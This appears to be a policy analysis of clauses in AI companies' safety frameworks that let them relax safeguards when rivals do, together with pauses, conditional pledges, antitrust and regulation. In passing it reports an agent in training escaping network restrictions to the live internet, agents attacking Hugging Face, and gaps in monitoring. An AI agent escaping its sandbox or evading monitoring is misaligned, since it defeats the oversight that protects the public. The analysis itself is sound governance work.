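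The second condition does not cover most of the harm in this example. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If each attack costs a hospital $10 million, two more attacks add $20 million, which is thousands of times below that threshold. The managers could correctly report that the risk of severe harm had not risen, even though more dialysis patients had lost their treatment. OpenAI says that it handles smaller harms by other means, but section 4.3 does not require it to weigh those harms.

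OpenAI also considers rivals in an earlier section of the framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for each new release are sufficient. It must consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' dangerous models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The group might accept a weaker filter for this reason without formally changing the level that OpenAI requires. The earlier section doesn't include section 4.3's conditions of public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival.

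For some dangers, a rival's release cannot change whether OpenAI counts a model as dangerous. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological threats than the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same however many similar models rivals release. A rival's release could still affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires for such a model.

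In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added a second set of rules to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework contains no clause about rivals. If a model's remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. This rule has the form of the own-standard principle, although OpenAI gives no figure for the highest probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI would have to satisfy these rules even after an adjustment under section 4.3.

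OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. A competitor that skips such monitoring saves a lot of money, so the pressure to use a clause like section 4.3 will probably grow.

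OpenAI seems not to have replaced its April 2025 framework by early December. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still used that framework to classify its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, and it concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In November it described its new reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The April 2025 wording therefore appears to be the latest public version of the clause, and OpenAI has not said whether it will keep it.

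### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies' clauses are shorter. The wording below dates from 2025, and companies revise these documents often. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind updated *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the company's third framework.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. It still says that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also says that it may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. These security levels concern protection against theft, where comparison with public models is easier to defend because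 a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equally good one.

Meta compares its models with others at an earlier stage, when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need its strictest treatment. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If A and B release equally dangerous programs, the scenario could occur with either one alone, so on a literal reading of the test neither reaches the threshold. This is the same problem as in the case of the two killers who shoot at the same moment. GovAI finds it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

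Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the abilities people already get from existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon doesn't mention rivals' models, but "existing tools" could include them. Under both tests, a model can count as less dangerous because someone else has released a similar one.

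### What the European Code of Practice permits

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats safety, which includes preventing misuse, separately from security, which means protecting a model from theft. Under the Code's sixth commitment, a developer need not meet the security requirements for a model if anyone can download a more capable one.

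Outsiders can check the fact this exemption depends on by downloading the open model and testing it. The exemption doesn't cover other safeguards, such as filters against misuse. GovAI considers it unclear whether developers may also use competitors' models as a baseline for safety risks.

The Code contains another comparison, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer can skip some of the assessment work for such a model, but only if it has found the reference model's risks acceptable and knows that model well enough to make the comparison. B's unguarded program would meet neither condition, just as it failed the French rules for new metro lines. OpenAI uses this provision in its Frontier Governance Framework to decide when it may leave a model report unchanged.

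### The clauses compared

In the table, "none" means that the clause itself contains no such requirement. A company's general procedures may still apply.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Floor | Disclosure | Who approves | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Case by case, for example better-than-even odds within two years | None | None | OpenAI, by agreement with the rival | Does not lower them; OpenAI stops competing |
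| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | None | None | None | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Lowers only |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None | None | The overall risk, including Anthropic's own | None named | Lowers only |
| Anthropic 3.4, when in the lead | A highly capable model and no close competitor | "Clear evidence" of the lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Raises, until the lead is gone |
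| Anthropic 3.4, marginal risk | High risk across the industry, and a decision that rests partly on marginal risk | Comparison with competitors | The company's own plans | Absolute risk, the comparison, benefits and advocacy | Board and trust as well, if marginal risk plays a major role | Can justify going ahead; does not raise |
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | More protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Lowers only |
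| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | None | None | None | None named | Can lower security |
| Meta, 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without this model | None | None | None | None named | Can keep a model below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | Existing tools already give similar help | Comparison with those tools | None | None | None named | Can keep a model below a threshold |
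| EU Code, security | A more capable model is free to download | Comparison of capabilities | The Code's safety commitments | None | None named | Removes security duties only |

Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's section 4.3 come closest to matching. OpenAI's adds a margin, but the margin protects little if firms underrate each other's safeguards. Anthropic's was looser than careful matching because it did not hold the company to its rival's level. Google DeepMind's clause permits matching for security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not promise to follow the least cautious firm, but their tests may become easier to pass as other firms release more dangerous models.

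The 2023 exception and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fit the own-standard principle best. Anthropic's current policy fits it only in part. The company's plans do not become weaker when rivals are careless, and it must state absolute risk, so the total danger is not overlooked. But its promise to contain catastrophic risk applies only while it leads its competitors, and the board and the trust may approve a high risk because others already impose it.

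No company appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under any of these clauses. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using section 4.3, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not done so. It is little evidence about companies that have not promised an announcement, or about comparisons made within an ordinary safety review. Anthropic rewrote its policy for a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, but wrote in July 2026 that this "has not yet arisen". The largest known effect of rivals on Anthropic's rules is therefore the rewrite, made in anticipation of that situation.

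InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it does not know whether other laboratories' standards are comparable. OpenAI could therefore hardly meet its own condition of rigorous confirmation today.

### Drafting or auditing a clause on rivals

The weak points of these clauses suggest what a drafter should write and what an auditor should look for.

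1. Require that the rival has already released the dangerous model, so that two firms cannot justify their cuts by forecasts about each other.

2. Name the tests that would establish the rival's capability and the strength of its safeguards, and say who will run them. Outside evaluators with access to both firms would be less biased than the firm itself. METR has already examined internal data at Anthropic, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It would presumably need both companies' permission to compare them.

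3. Deal with accidents, misuse and theft separately, because a rival's release affects the value of each safeguard differently.

4. Fix the baseline at a date, and keep a running total of all reductions since then, so that small steps cannot add up unnoticed.

5. Describe the lowest permitted safeguards without mentioning the rival, or the floor will fall with the rival's precautions. An auditor should also ask what evidence would show that the firm has met the floor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds it unclear what level of assurance would satisfy even OpenAI's ordinary standard for High capability.

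6. Count serious harms that fall short of a catastrophe, which OpenAI's section 4.3 does not require the company to weigh.

7. Publish the decision and the absolute risk before the change takes effect. Hospitals then have time to protect themselves, and other firms don't have to guess what has happened. The clause has to make this compulsory because a firm has a motive to stay silent. GovAI warns that a firm which recognises a risk, takes precautions and later weakens them may face greater legal liability, since it can no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

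8. Give the final decision to people who can refuse and who do not profit from the release, and let them decide when the clause applies. If managers classify the cases themselves, they can avoid the stricter procedure by calling the rival's role minor.

9. Set an end date, and require the firm to restore its safeguards unless it proves its case again. None of the clauses that let a company lower its safeguards expressly obliges it to raise them again when the rival does. Without such a duty, a rival's brief lapse can lower the whole industry's precautions for years.

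10. State when a rival's conduct requires more caution. A clause that only lets A relax wastes what A can learn from harm done with B's program.

11. Check the rest of the framework for other places where rivals' models count, such as the definition of a dangerous model or the ordinary safety review. The conditions in the main clause protect nobody if managers can reach the same result through another section.

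12. Forbid the firm to amend the clause while a decision that depends on it is pending. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision lets a firm correct its mistakes, but managers under pressure from a rival should not be able to rewrite the rule that restrains them.

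## What a firm can do besides matching its rivals or stopping alone

Even a well-drafted clause on rivals only tells A's managers when they may lower their safeguards. They can also respond to B without copying it or leaving the market. In rough order of how much each option asks of the firm, A can

1. publish the absolute risk of its program,
2. keep a fixed floor under its safeguards and compete above it,
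3. pause for a set time,
4. promise restraint if others join,
5. agree on shared standards with its rivals, or
6. seek a law that binds them all.

Firm A can publish information about the risk, keep to a minimum safety standard or pause without anyone's permission, but none of these steps makes Firm B's program safer. Joint promises, shared standards and laws might, but A needs other people to agree to them.

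### Publishing the absolute risk

Firm A could publish its estimate that criminals will carry out eight successful attacks on the region's hospitals this year, or ten if A drops its filters. This helps if readers can act on the figures, though a patient with only one hospital nearby can do little with them. Hospitals can disconnect old machines, and a regulator who had heard only that A "adds two attacks" would learn about the other eight.

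A may lose customers if it publishes its risk and B doesn't, and publishing could make A easier to sue, so A has a motive to be vague. Mowshowitz values AI companies' risk reports because they often reveal embarrassing things about the company, but he doesn't see how a legal duty to write them could stop a company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

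### A fixed floor, and the American renunciation of 1969

A might set a minimum standard that it keeps whatever B does, such as never selling to a customer whose identity it has not checked, and compete with B on price and quality. This works if enough customers want what A can still offer. A would lose the customers who wanted no checks, and the approach fails if A can't survive without them or if its managers lower the standard when sales fall.

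Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed the idea behind such a floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. This is close to the own-standard principle and hard to reconcile with section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, which lets the company relax safeguards because of a rival.

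The United States set itself a floor of this kind on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence, such as vaccines. He did not make the decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. "A Farewell to Germs" (Jonathan Tucker, *International Security*, 2002) describes several reasons for it. The weapons were unreliable in battle, and the country could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. American research might also have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

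The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, so neither side could easily check the other.

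The renunciation therefore failed to restrain the rival, but that doesn't mean the United States should have kept its weapons. Its protection never depended on having the same weapon as its opponent, and a second arsenal would have added its own risk of accidents. Similarly, A doesn't need an unguarded program to protect hospitals from B's. However, Nixon gave up weapons his advisers considered of little military use, whereas A would give up sales it may need.

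### The pauses of 2026

A pause is useful only if the firm knows what to do with the time. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show researchers how a dangerous model behaves. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

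OpenAI paused development twice in 2026. In August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company had never before paused any development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

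The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company ended that training run permanently. It also suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

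A firm can end a pause on a set date or when it has met a condition. Outsiders can check a date more easily, but the work may not be finished by then. A condition avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge whether the firm has met it, and in September OpenAI made that judgment itself. Three weeks after training resumed, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

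Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pauses cost. The company spoke in August of "great cost" without giving a figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense came from the attack rather than the pause. The extra monitoring is a continuing expense. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet. This illustrates that a firm that pauses can expect its rivals to keep working, though it is no evidence that Anthropic exploited the pause, because a release takes more than two days to prepare.

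Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security during the delay and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These repairs are a better sign that the pause is useful than its length is, though the figure is Anthropic's own count. The training delay probably had little effect on current sales, since Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. Anthropic's separate hold on the general release of newer models probably costs it more.

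Neither company made these pauses conditional on the other pausing, so the pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its work alone for weeks, but not that it could do so for a year.

Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but suggested the less demanding step of keeping new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins that happened during training and testing.

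### Five firms and a conditional promise

Suppose firms A, B, C, D and E each promise to hold back their programs if at least three of the other four do. If all five keep their word, each sees four others holding back, one more than it needs. If E cheats, the remaining four each still see three others holding back, so they keep holding back too. If D also cheats, A, B and C each see only two, so all three may release.

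Suppose A thinks that each rival will keep its word with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the four will do so is

*q*⁴ + 4*q*³(1 − *q*)

If A had instead promised to hold back only if all four others did, the chance of meeting its condition would be just *q*⁴.

| A's trust in each rival | At least three of four keep their word | All four keep their word |
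|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.6% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| 70% | 65.2% | 24.0% |
| 60% | 47.5% | 13.0% |

Suppose the payoffs are those of the trust dilemma, but depend on whether at least three of A's four rivals hold back instead of on whether B is cautious. A then does better by holding back whenever the chance that at least three will do so is above one half. For that, A must believe each rival has about a 61% chance of holding back, or about 84% if A requires all four to do so.

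Suppose A thinks each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, then hears a rumour that E is preparing a secret release. If A stops trusting E altogether, it needs B, C and D all to keep their word. The chance of that is 0.9³, or 73%, so A still holds back. If the promise had required all four rivals to comply, the rumour alone would have ended A's restraint.

If A doubts D as well, it can count on only two firms, so it releases. If D and E were both honest, the other four keep holding back without A, but if one more firm leaves, the rest release too. If D was honest but E was cheating, A's release leaves B, C and D with only two others each, so all five release.

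A might release even if it trusts every rival's honesty. If it believes that B and C have each stopped trusting D and E, it will expect B and C to release, leaving too few firms to meet A's own condition for holding back. Private assurances to A won't solve this, because A also has to know what B and C believe. An inspector who reported to all five firms at the same time would help more.

The firms also need a common date on which at least four of them start holding back. Otherwise all five can wait for each other without breaking a promise, because no firm's condition is met while nobody is holding back.

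Anthropic made a promise of this general kind in June 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic wanted an agreement to specify what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide, but the quoted sentence does not give the number of developers that had to join. If Anthropic meant all of them, one refusal would release it from the promise. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A stated number, such as three of four, would have denied any single developer a veto.

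Public appeals have the same weakness if nobody promises anything specific. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, safety experts signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Both Amodei and OpenAI later adopted the word "pacing", so the letter may have influenced how the companies described their plans, but this is weaker evidence that it caused any of their pauses.

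### DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs

In the 1970s, the American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised Congress that year, and the public in newspaper advertisements in 1975, that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

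The pledge did not mention competitors, but DuPont kept the right to judge the evidence. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked less likely. It later argued that neither the market nor the law gave customers a reason to pay more for a substitute. Edward Parson describes these years in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In 1986, DuPont began supporting international limits. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve CFC production over roughly a decade.

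In early 1988, three American senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the populated northern latitudes. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

The treaty alone doesn't explain that decision, because it required a cut only half as large. The timing suggests that the panel's report mattered a great deal, but by then DuPont also knew that its competitors faced limits and that customers would need substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in "There's Money in the Air" (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from regulation because it was well placed to sell those substitutes.

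For A, this case is a warning about promising to act when "the evidence" requires it. DuPont left that condition vague, decided for itself whether it had been met, and kept producing CFCs for 13 years. The case also gives some hope, because a company that resists acting alone may act quickly once rules bind its rivals. But DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, while an AI developer that holds back its best model may have nothing as profitable to sell.

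### Shared standards

The five firms could agree on a test that every program must pass, instead of all promising to stop. For example, a firm might sell its program only if the filters blocked 95% of a set of attacks chosen by an independent laboratory. This works if the test measures the danger and the laboratory can examine every firm's product. The firms would give up some secrecy and some freedom to choose their own methods. The agreement fails if they set a low pass mark or build filters that block the attacks in the test and few others.

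Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for AI developers on 22 November. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In its usual form, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's published score for GPT-3.5 is about 0.99, and its latest models score below 0.8, so the company presumably uses a different scale.

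Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. One advantage of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is that developers can measure it early, before anyone has built a product with the model. But they would all have to use the same texts and units, and a firm could cheat by training on those texts. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki wants to use other measurements too, which would help with this last problem.

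On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, developers would also have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Until somebody settles these points, a developer can support the proposal without giving anything up.

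Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their plans into steps they take alone and steps that need others.

| Subject | What the company does alone | What it wants from or with others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside evaluators | Has begun to work with evaluators inside the company | A law requiring the same of every frontier developer |
| Anthropic, AI that improves AI | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
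| Anthropic, pace of development | Delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Common limits among democracies, then coordination with China |
| OpenAI, training | Paused in August and September | Tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries |
| OpenAI, capability limits | Publishes its perplexity scores | Common thresholds and safeguards |

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require, though it says it may lengthen its own. Work on safety and security is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The same program might help both to find flaws in a model and to make it more capable.

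### Whether competitors may agree to hold back

Antitrust law is an obstacle to both joint pauses and shared limits. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification, including agreements merely to restrict output. A promise among A, B and C not to sell their programs looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

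Felstead explains how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each firm decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low, because the law applies only if there is an agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each firm and the same auditor are safer, but one firm's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products. Firms need clear commitments, checks and penalties to trust one another, but a court could use these as proof of an illegal agreement.

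Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification might not help the firms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any sale. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that view.

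This uncertainty also discourages cooperation that doesn't restrict anyone's output. Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security. Such contact may be even harder for smaller companies, which have less money for legal reviews. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead notes that Anthropic had asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination are lawful.

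The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce American antitrust law, opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors in February 2026. An article in Lawfare proposes that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues in its comments to the inquiry that collaboration can help competition, and that the agencies should ask whether a particular arrangement is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing information about a flaw in the filters would be easy to defend under that test, but a joint refusal to sell would not.

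A should not use antitrust law as an excuse for removing its filters, because it can keep them without any agreement. There are also good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, since five firms that agree on a safety standard might also use their meetings to raise prices or keep a sixth firm out. Felstead therefore wants only a narrow exception for safety, with conditions that would stop firms from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

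### A law that binds every firm

If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, A could obey without making an agreement with B. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, though the least likely in the near term. The law would also address the complaint that caution puts only careful firms at a disadvantage. It would work only if a regulator could detect violations and impose penalties large enough to deter them. A would lose some freedom, and the law could fail if Congress acted too late, set the standard too low or gave the regulator too few skilled staff.

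Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for such a law, says that requiring companies to publish their safety practices is no longer enough. In November, Amodei said federal legislation should include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and slower development at the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed.

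Amodei also wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic can already follow such a rule for its own models, but only a government can impose it on a developer that refuses. Mowshowitz worries that a company could satisfy the rules on reports and testing by producing the required documents and changing little else.

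### The charge that rules protect the leaders

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. It warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant firm shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. The worry is reasonable even if Amodei means well, because a large developer can pay for evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than a new company can.

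Still, a rule can be good for both the public and the company that proposed it. DuPont may have gained from the end of CFCs, which also benefited everyone the ozone layer protects. A better test of the charge is who would bear the burden of each rule. A waiting period after each model that advances the frontier burdens the leaders and gives other firms time to catch up. The fixed cost of audits falls most heavily on small firms, so lawmakers could exempt models far below the frontier or pay for their tests. Karpf adds that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, which is a reason for the public to write the rules rather than leave them to the leading firms.

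### The charge that restraint helps China

President Trump refuses to slow down because he believes the winner in AI gains an overwhelming advantage. How much a delay helps China depends on how long it is compared with the American lead. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead. If so, a six-week industry-wide delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, assuming it stopped all their progress and China did not slow down.

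A permanent waiting period could take away more of the American companies' lead. If each company produced two frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time, the waits would add up to four to six months a year. If the waits delayed progress by their full length, a lead of six to twelve months would last between one and three years. The real loss would be much smaller, because companies could continue with other research and use older models in the meantime. But any effective rule would slow them somewhat, and the more it slowed them, the more of their lead they would lose to a rival that did not follow it.

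Amodei wants Washington to talk to Beijing as well as restrict chip sales, and he welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments have agreed on. A hotline lets governments warn each other, but neither can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and a country could escape the restrictions by joining. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat was an important reason so many countries joined. Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions while governments negotiate. Kept in place this way, they may slow China down, but they give it no comparable reason to accept a joint limit. Offering to relax some of them in return for verified restraint would give China such a reason, but could strengthen it if it cheated.
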